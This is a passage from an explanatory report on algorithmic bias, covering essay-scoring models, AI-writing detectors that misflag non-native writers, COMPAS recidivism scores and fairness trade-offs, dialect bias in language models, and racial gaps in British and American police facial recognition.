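| Japanese | 50 | 17.1% | 51.6% | −0.34 |

Underrepresentation in the 480 essays does not explain the pattern. Chinese speakers had the most training essays but still scored below average, while Korean and Spanish speakers had similar numbers of essays but opposite results.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may penalise features of East Asian writers' English that the marking guide does not count as faults. Or the bands may be too coarse. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, and if German speakers write better English on average, more of their high-band essays will deserve a 5. The second explanation fits the table well, because the last column closely tracks the share of essays that humans rated high. Measuring how much of the gap is bias would require the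 original scores, which ETS has not released, or re-marking the essays.

### Human raters as the yardstick

All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of the score gap between richer and poorer students, reports that the PERSUADE raters were trained for each topic and marked essays double-blind, with a third rater to settle disagreements. They also had anti-bias training and did not know a student's race, according to The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*. Asian students still scored higher than Black students, which The Learning Agency says may reflect inequalities in US schools.

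Even so, the raters often disagreed. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.745 on the scale that Badola and colleagues used, so the scorer's shortfall of about 0.03 for non-white students is small compared with the disagreement between raters. Blind marking also cannot hide a student's dialect or grammar. If raters marked some groups too harshly for these, their scores would contain label bias, and a fairer scorer would wrongly appear to favour those groups.

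Researchers could test the raters by correcting an essay's grammar without changing its argument and measuring how much the score rises. But grammar is one of the marking criteria, so someone would still have to decide how large a rise is fair.

### Plain English mistaken for machine writing

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many universities have used software that estimates whether a student's essay was written by AI. Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the probabilities for a text of $N$ words are $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

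$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A detector flags text when its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the words are to a language model, falls below a threshold. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had been picked from four equally likely words. Less likely words, with probabilities of 1/20, 1/40 and 1/80, have a perplexity of 40. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing has low perplexity. But people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and rely on common words, which also lowers perplexity, so a detector can flag their work by mistake. Simple sentence structure adds to the problem, according to the review *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*.

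In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven, as Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), also reports.

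The two sets of essays differed in more than first language, since the writers were of different ages and had different tasks. Liang and colleagues tested the cause more directly by having ChatGPT replace the word choices in the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding ones. The detectors then flagged far fewer of those essays, and they flagged more of the American essays after the words in them were simplified. So an honest student could avoid suspicion by using ChatGPT. A cheat could too, since the best detection rate for ChatGPT's own college admission essays fell from 100% to 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in more literary language.

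A detector with a single perplexity threshold has the same weakness as the imaginary employer's single cut-off for two groups. Lowering the threshold protects non-native writers but lets through more machine-written text. A detector that learns from examples of both groups' writing can use signs other than perplexity.

### Later tests and the number of students accused

Later tests found much smaller gaps. Turnitin, one of the most widely used detectors in universities, wrongly flagged a little over 1% of texts by both native and non-native writers in a 2023 test by the company itself, which covered texts of at least 300 words. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. AI writing is harder to detect in coursework, because topics vary more and students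 can edit what a chatbot writes.

Some commercial detectors have improved too. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best one they tested, Pangram, flagged almost no human-written texts of medium length or longer. Their texts included news articles, reviews and résumés, so the result may not apply to essays by students who are not native English speakers. Liang and colleagues' figure is therefore weak evidence about today's detectors, but it remains prominent. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a post by the head of an education technology company, opens with the 2023 test.

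Even a low false positive rate produces many wrongful accusations. If 1,000 students each submit one essay they wrote themselves, a rate of 1% means 10 wrongful accusations, and 5% means 50. If each student submits ten such essays and the errors are independent, about 96 students will be wrongly flagged at least once at a rate of 1%, and about 401 at 5%. In practice, a student with a plain style will probably use it in every essay, so fewer students would be flagged, but some of them repeatedly.

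An average false-positive rate can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 students are non-native speakers, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is still about 1%, but non-native speakers make up about half of the students wrongly flagged, despite being only 5% of all students. A university could check for this by running its detector on essays that students wrote by hand under supervision and comparing the results by first language.

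### University policies in 2026

Many universities have stopped using AI detectors or limit the use of a flag as evidence. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, surveyed nine South African universities. Some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said that a flag could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct. In the United States, Yale has disabled Turnitin's detector and Cornell considers detection unlikely to be a workable solution, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Such decisions can also have reasons other than accuracy. Arcadia University let its contract lapse because Turnitin had changed the terms, according to the university's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

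Washington State University cancelled its contract for an AI detector in February 2026. Token Runner reports that the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, so a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,500 wrongful flags. The university's hearing boards cleared the student in a third of the AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, because the only evidence was the detector's result.

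## Scoring defendants' risk of reoffending

Courts and parole boards across the United States use software to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. A wrong prediction that someone will reoffend can help keep them in jail. The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now called equivant, developed in 2004. In 2016 a dispute over whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants led researchers to work out which kinds of fairness a risk score can achieve at the same time.

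### What COMPAS asks and how judges use it

The assessment draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and takes about an hour. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* lists 137 items on subjects including criminal history, the current charge, family, friends, work, housing and attitudes. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these items identify a person's needs and do not affect the risk scores. Equivant keeps the weights used in the scores secret.

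COMPAS gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The general score is supposed to predict a new offence within two years.

Some courts use the scores before trial, to help decide whom to release, and others use them in sentencing. The leading case on sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the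 crime and Loomis's record, when refusing probation. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, for example when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as the score does not determine the outcome. It also required that judges receive written warnings, including that the tool's weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

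### ProPublica's count of errors

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only those assessed before trial and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The table shows its results for Black and white defendants. The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated higher risk who had a new arrest.

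| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

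### The reply that the scores were calibrated

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row of the table shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and agreed. In the low, medium and high bands, 29%, 53% and 73% of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 35%, 56% and 75% of Black defendants. So COMPAS did not exaggerate Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants'. It also ranked people about equally well within each race, with an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

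Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a good argument against Broward's use of COMPAS, but because the county did use it before trial, ProPublica had reason to test it there. They also criticized ProPublica for grouping medium scores with high ones. Counting only high scores lowers the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increases the ratio between them.

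ProPublica's data mistakenly included some people who had been rearrested but whose two-year follow-up was not yet over. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflates the base rates and positive predictive values in the table but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

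Both sides were right because they divided the same errors by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who were 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of all the Black defendants it flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants, who were 23% of the white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of all the white defendants it flagged.

### Why the error rates had to differ

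Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these measures are tied together by an equation. Take a group of $N$ defendants and let $p$ be its base rate, the share who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, so the number it correctly flags is

$$TP = N \times p \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correctly flagged person, there are therefore $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrongly flagged ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for instance, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones. The number of people wrongly flagged is

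$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the $N(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates $p$, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the tool correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 43%. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, it correctly flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of 29%.

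A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% while keeping PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%.

In Broward, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and the lower false negative rate for Black defendants multiplies it by another 1.4. Their slightly higher PPV lowers it a little.

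### When a score can satisfy every condition

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, which needs no threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
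- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let $x$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $y$ the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

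If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, this equation can hold for both only when $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The theorem also applies to judges who estimate risk without software.

### Why more records would not close the gap

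Chouldechova's equation doesn't depend on the size of each group. The Broward data already includes more Black defendants (3,696) than white ones (2,454). Copying every white defendant's record to even up the numbers would leave the white base rate at 39%. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, in which removing every Black defendant from the COMPAS training data hardly changed the gap.

A developer could equalise the base rates in the training data by deleting the records of Black defendants who had new arrests. But the base rates in court would stay the same, so the model would lose its calibration and underestimate Black defendants' risk of arrest, which would replace one kind of unfairness with another.

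Some gaps, such as COMPAS's poor calibration by sex, are easier to fix. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A tool that takes sex into account can correct this. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Arrest records as a label

Courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the person again. Arrest is therefore a proxy label. An arrest can be mistaken, and most offending does not lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015, when police solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of reported property crimes.

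Missed crimes distort risk scores more when police miss a larger share in one group than in another. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another crime. Police patrol one group's neighbourhood heavily and catch 75% of its reoffenders, but catch only 50% in the other group. The recorded reoffending rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both. A tool trained on these records would rate the first group as 50% riskier, and it would still pass a calibration test because the test uses the same arrest records.

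Nobody knows how much of the gap in Broward arose this way. Flores and colleagues themselves say that the difference in arrest rates reflects both defendants' behaviour and the justice system's. If police were more likely to catch Black offenders, a score calibrated for arrest would overstate Black defendants' risk of crime relative to white defendants'. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) place more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court.

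Courts also never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released, just as the employer has no performance records for rejected applicants. If judges jail people for reasons that the data does not record, the outcomes of released defendants do not reliably predict how the jailed ones would have behaved.

### Which measure a court should equalise

Calibration lets a judge read a score the same way for defendants of any race. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues note, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race. Equalising error rates usually requires a different threshold for each race, so a court might detain a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same estimated risk. Sam Corbett-Davies and other critics add that this would somewhat reduce public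 safety, because the court would release some people with a higher risk than others it detains.

False positive rates also depend on whom the police arrest. Suppose Broward's police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, COMPAS had rated them all low risk, and none had been arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, but the same 805 people would still have been wrongly flagged.

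The case for equal error rates starts from the point that a Black defendant who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a white defendant who will not reoffend. Chouldechova calculates from Broward's error rates that if a flag added 12 months in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. Even after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the charge, the odds of a wrong flag were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

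Calibration alone is also weak protection. A tool that gave every Black defendant in Broward a risk of 51% and every white defendant 39% would be perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 50%, it would flag every Black defendant and no white ones.

Chouldechova suggests that it is sometimes better to let PPV differ between groups, since a modest difference allows much more equal error rates. This compromise is most attractive when flagged defendants are detained, and less so when they are given drug treatment or help finding work.

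Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that making a tool fairer may reduce how well it predicts arrests, but that if arrests are a biased record of crime, the fairer tool could predict actual crime just as well or better. That would undercut the public-safety objection to fairer tools, but it depends on how far arrest records misstate each group's offending, which the Broward data cannot show. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. Without such data, it is also hard to prove that a fairer tool would be more accurate.

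They also report that race itself raises COMPAS scores and that common prediction models amplify the bias in the data. The evidence is limited because ProPublica's data lacks most of the answers defendants give in the interview. ProPublica gathered the data to test COMPAS, so models trained on it are not copies of Northpointe's tool.

### Risk tools in use

How much these differences matter depends on whether judges act on the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. The first randomised field trial, in Wisconsin, covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores defendants on nine factors. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But they made about as many wrong decisions, whether too strict or too lenient, as judges who did not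 see them, and this held across race and sex.

Judges can also add bias when they depart from a recommendation. In Virginia, judges who overrode a sentencing tool tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. The tool's influence declined over time, which suggests that judges were not becoming dependent on it.

The tools are only moderately accurate. In one systematic review of six tools used before trial, including COMPAS and the PSA, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. In a well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. However, they learned after each case whether they had been right, and people did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback.

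Comparisons between algorithms and real judges have also had mixed results. A 2018 simulation on past bail decisions found that a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. But a 2025 analysis of the PSA found that its recommendations were harsher than judges' decisions and produced more false positives. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that a minority of judges did better than an algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details the algorithm lacked.

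*Triage Score* (2026) proposes a tool based on the expected consequences of each decision a judge could make, rather than on risk alone. A defendant might be high risk, for example, but no less likely to offend if the judge sets cash bail. The paper uses data from a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah.

A score can also matter after someone has corrected it. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi, and staff can change its rating if they give reasons. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes reported cases in which staff had lowered a prisoner's high score, but prosecutors still cited the original one to oppose parole.

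### Language models and African American English

Most risk tools apply a simple formula to a few recorded facts. A language model can also respond to how a person speaks. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which *Nature* published under another title. They used pairs of texts that had the same meaning and did not mention race. One text in each pair was in Standard American English and the other was in African American English, where, for example, "she be working" describes something she does regularly.

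The researchers put each text into prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured which words the model was likely to produce next. The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models returned a guilty verdict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they returned a death sentence rather than life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

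The texts contained no information about the alleged crime, so the dialect itself must have affected the verdicts. No court decides cases without such information, and dialect might affect a model's verdicts less if the model were given real evidence.

A test that states the defendant's race could miss this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the models in Hofmann's study were comparatively positive about African Americans when a prompt named their race. The contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training seems to have reduced their openly racist statements without removing their bias against the dialect.

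Later research suggests that the problem persists, though it has studied traits and preferences rather than verdicts. Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that models linked dialect with stereotyped traits more strongly when they saw both versions of a tweet together. Direct comparison had also magnified small preferences in the résumé audits. Naming the dialects made the bias worse. Further training on matched pairs reduced the bias for some traits when the models judged one tweet at a time, but did so less consistently when they compared tweets directly.

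Human feedback may add to the bias. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to adjust a language model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American English than for mainstream English, and often scored it lower.

Underrepresentation may be part of the cause. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English appears in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. This shortage could explain why models misunderstand the dialect, but it does not by itself explain why they associate it with crime. They may have learned that association from prejudice in their training text. Researchers could separate the two causes by training otherwise identical models on different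 amounts of ordinary writing in the dialect and repeating the hypothetical trials.

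## Police facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use facial recognition to identify unknown people, usually in footage from a CCTV camera, doorbell or phone. The software lists people who look similar, and officers should then look for other evidence before arresting anyone. If they don't, they can jail an innocent person who happens to look like the suspect. A test published in 2025 found that the software British police use produced far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people.

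### How a face search works

Facial recognition software uses a neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. According to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, developers train the network by giving it pairs of photographs and adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. The training data often consists of millions of photographs from the internet, many of celebrities. The trained network can then compare photographs of people who were not in that data.

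British police mainly search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that they run about 25,000 searches a month. A search works like this:

1. An officer uploads a picture of the unknown person.
2. The software compares it with every photograph in the database and gives each one a similarity score.
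3. It lists the photographs that score above a threshold, with the highest first.
4. A trained operator judges by eye whether any of them shows the same person.
5. An investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence.

A large database makes chance resemblances more likely. If any two strangers had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a search of 180,000 strangers would return at least one false match about 16% of the time, and a search of 19 million would return 19 false matches on average.

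### Gender Shades and the American tests

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, but the study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test face matching by demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

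NIST's 2019 report covered 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched photos of different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. False matches were generally more common for women than for men, and for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, but some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces.

Accuracy has improved since then, but large gaps remain. In March 2025, even the best system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software. The ratio alone does not show how common the errors are, since rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 358,000, for example, would produce it.

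### The test of Britain's national search

The software used to search the Police National Database comes from Cognitec, a German company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version that police use, which dates from 2020.

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

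Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it would also return a list of strangers whenever the person was not in the database. The table shows, for each threshold, the share of searches that found the right person and the false positive rates.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
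|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. The exact ratio is uncertain because the rate for white subjects seems to come from one volunteer's photographs, but the difference is statistically significant.

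A match is therefore less reliable for some groups than for others. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, and 200 people in each set are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the searches for Black women would find about 199 of those 200 people, but another 79 searches would return only strangers. The searches for white women would find about 197, and only about one other search would return a stranger. More than a quarter of the results for Black women would be wrong, compared with under 1% for white women.

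A false positive harms someone in the database who is not the person in the picture but usually belongs to the same demographic group.

### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive, but the share of missed matches rose from 1% to 8%. That share rose from 1% to 17% for Black men, but only to 2% for Asian subjects. A missed match rarely harms the person in the picture, but police lose a lead. A threshold of 0.85 was a reasonable compromise, since it missed 2.6% of matches and the remaining gaps in false positives were not statistically significant.

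The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, though, whereas police often have only a blurred still. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

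The police documents do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from lowest to highest lost only about 8% of correct matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their results. Either many of those lost results showed the wrong people, or correct matches score much lower when the picture is poor.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police used. However, the government's *Summary* says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps were large.

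The Home Office received the first findings about the problem in March 2024, but ministers did not learn of them until that October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only about a week before the public did in December 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

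### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Pictures of the same person scored at least 3,981, and pictures of different people scored at most 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no errors for any group.

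Group differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold low enough to give a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by race were not statistically significant. At a very high threshold, the algorithm missed 9.8% of matches for Black women and 4.7% for Black men, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory did not test blurred pictures, which could lower the scores of correct matches, or a database 100 times larger, which could contain closer lookalikes. Either effect would narrow the error-free range.

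Police still seem to use Cognitec's software for national searches, rather than the new algorithm. In December 2025 the government planned to trial the new algorithm in early 2026, but on 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) stated that forces could start adopting it "from next year". Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024.

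Live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, uses different software, made by NEC, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

### Training data, cameras and the threshold

Cognitec's software tends to give higher similarity scores to photos of two different Black women than to photos of two different white men, so a single threshold produces different error rates for the two groups. A higher threshold for Black women would reduce the gap, but police would have to decide the race of an unknown person and search differently because of it. The threshold also does not explain why the scores differ.

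Underrepresentation in the training data is a plausible reason. If the data contains few Black women, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and it may give two strangers similar numbers. NIST's results for algorithms developed in Asia support this explanation, because their developers probably used more Asian faces, but those algorithms may have differed in other ways too. FAS also names unbalanced data as a cause, while noting that companies generally do not give details of their training sets. Isolating this cause requires training the same network on different mixes of faces, and researchers have built balanced datasets for such experiments.

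Cameras may also contribute, because an underexposed photograph of dark skin loses detail, which could make two strangers look more alike. But poor exposure cannot easily explain why, at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, since the laboratory photographed both groups with the same equipment. A shortage of Black women in the training data could explain the gap, and so could differences in hair or make-up.

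Image quality matters more in police work than it did in the test, where every group had the same kinds of photographs. According to FAS, the gaps between groups are likely to be larger in uncontrolled settings, though harder to measure.

### Who is in the database

False positives also depend on how many similar people the database contains. In the Cognitec test, the false positive rate at 0.80 was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. Half the photographs in the database showed people aged about 22 to 40. A 25-year-old therefore had many more potential lookalikes of the same age than a 60-year-old, which could explain part of the gap even if the training data were not at fault.

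The mix of people police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
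| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false matches is about nine times their share of arrests. But this calculation still used the test's balanced database. If the 19 million photographs in the national database were divided among groups in proportion to arrests, about 13 million would show white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test. About 190,000 would show Black women, only six times the test's number. A search for a white man would have far more chances to find a lookalike than it did in the test, so the racial gap may be smaller in real searches.

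Even software with the same error rate for every group would still put some groups at greater risk. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales but about 10% of the arrests in these figures, so they are more likely to be in the database. According to Wilding and Milmo's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, the database also includes large numbers of people whom prosecutors never charged.

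### Arrests and inspections in Britain

The database included Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage. Police had photographed him in 2021, when they wrongly arrested him after he was the victim of an attack. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a search later matched him to footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, 100 miles from his home. Police held him for nearly ten hours, although he said that the burglar looked about ten years younger and had no beard, and offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day.

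Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force also said that its officers had compared the pictures and decided he was the burglar. Both accounts may be true. The human check is weak protection because the software has already picked out faces that resemble the suspect, so an officer who sees the resemblance adds little new information. An alibi is much better evidence because it does not depend on what anyone looks like.

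In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported similar failures, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some checked too little before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

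Police ran 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That share is a poor measure of accuracy, because a lower match threshold produces more matches whether or not they are correct.

A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced new laws on police facial recognition. The Home Office plans to require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. But testing alone would not have solved the earlier problem, because the police already had independent test results for Cognitec's software when they returned to the lower threshold.

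### Wrongful arrests in the United States

According to FAS, at least nine wrongful arrests after a false face match had been documented in the United States by March 2026, and most of those arrested were Black. The table lists three of the cases FAS describes.

| Person | Accusation | Time in custody | Reason to doubt the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | Assault | 17 months | The picture was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face |
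| Porcha Woodruff | Carjacking | 11 hours | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the footage was not |
| A white grandmother from Tennessee | Bank fraud in North Dakota | Nearly six months | She had never been to North Dakota |

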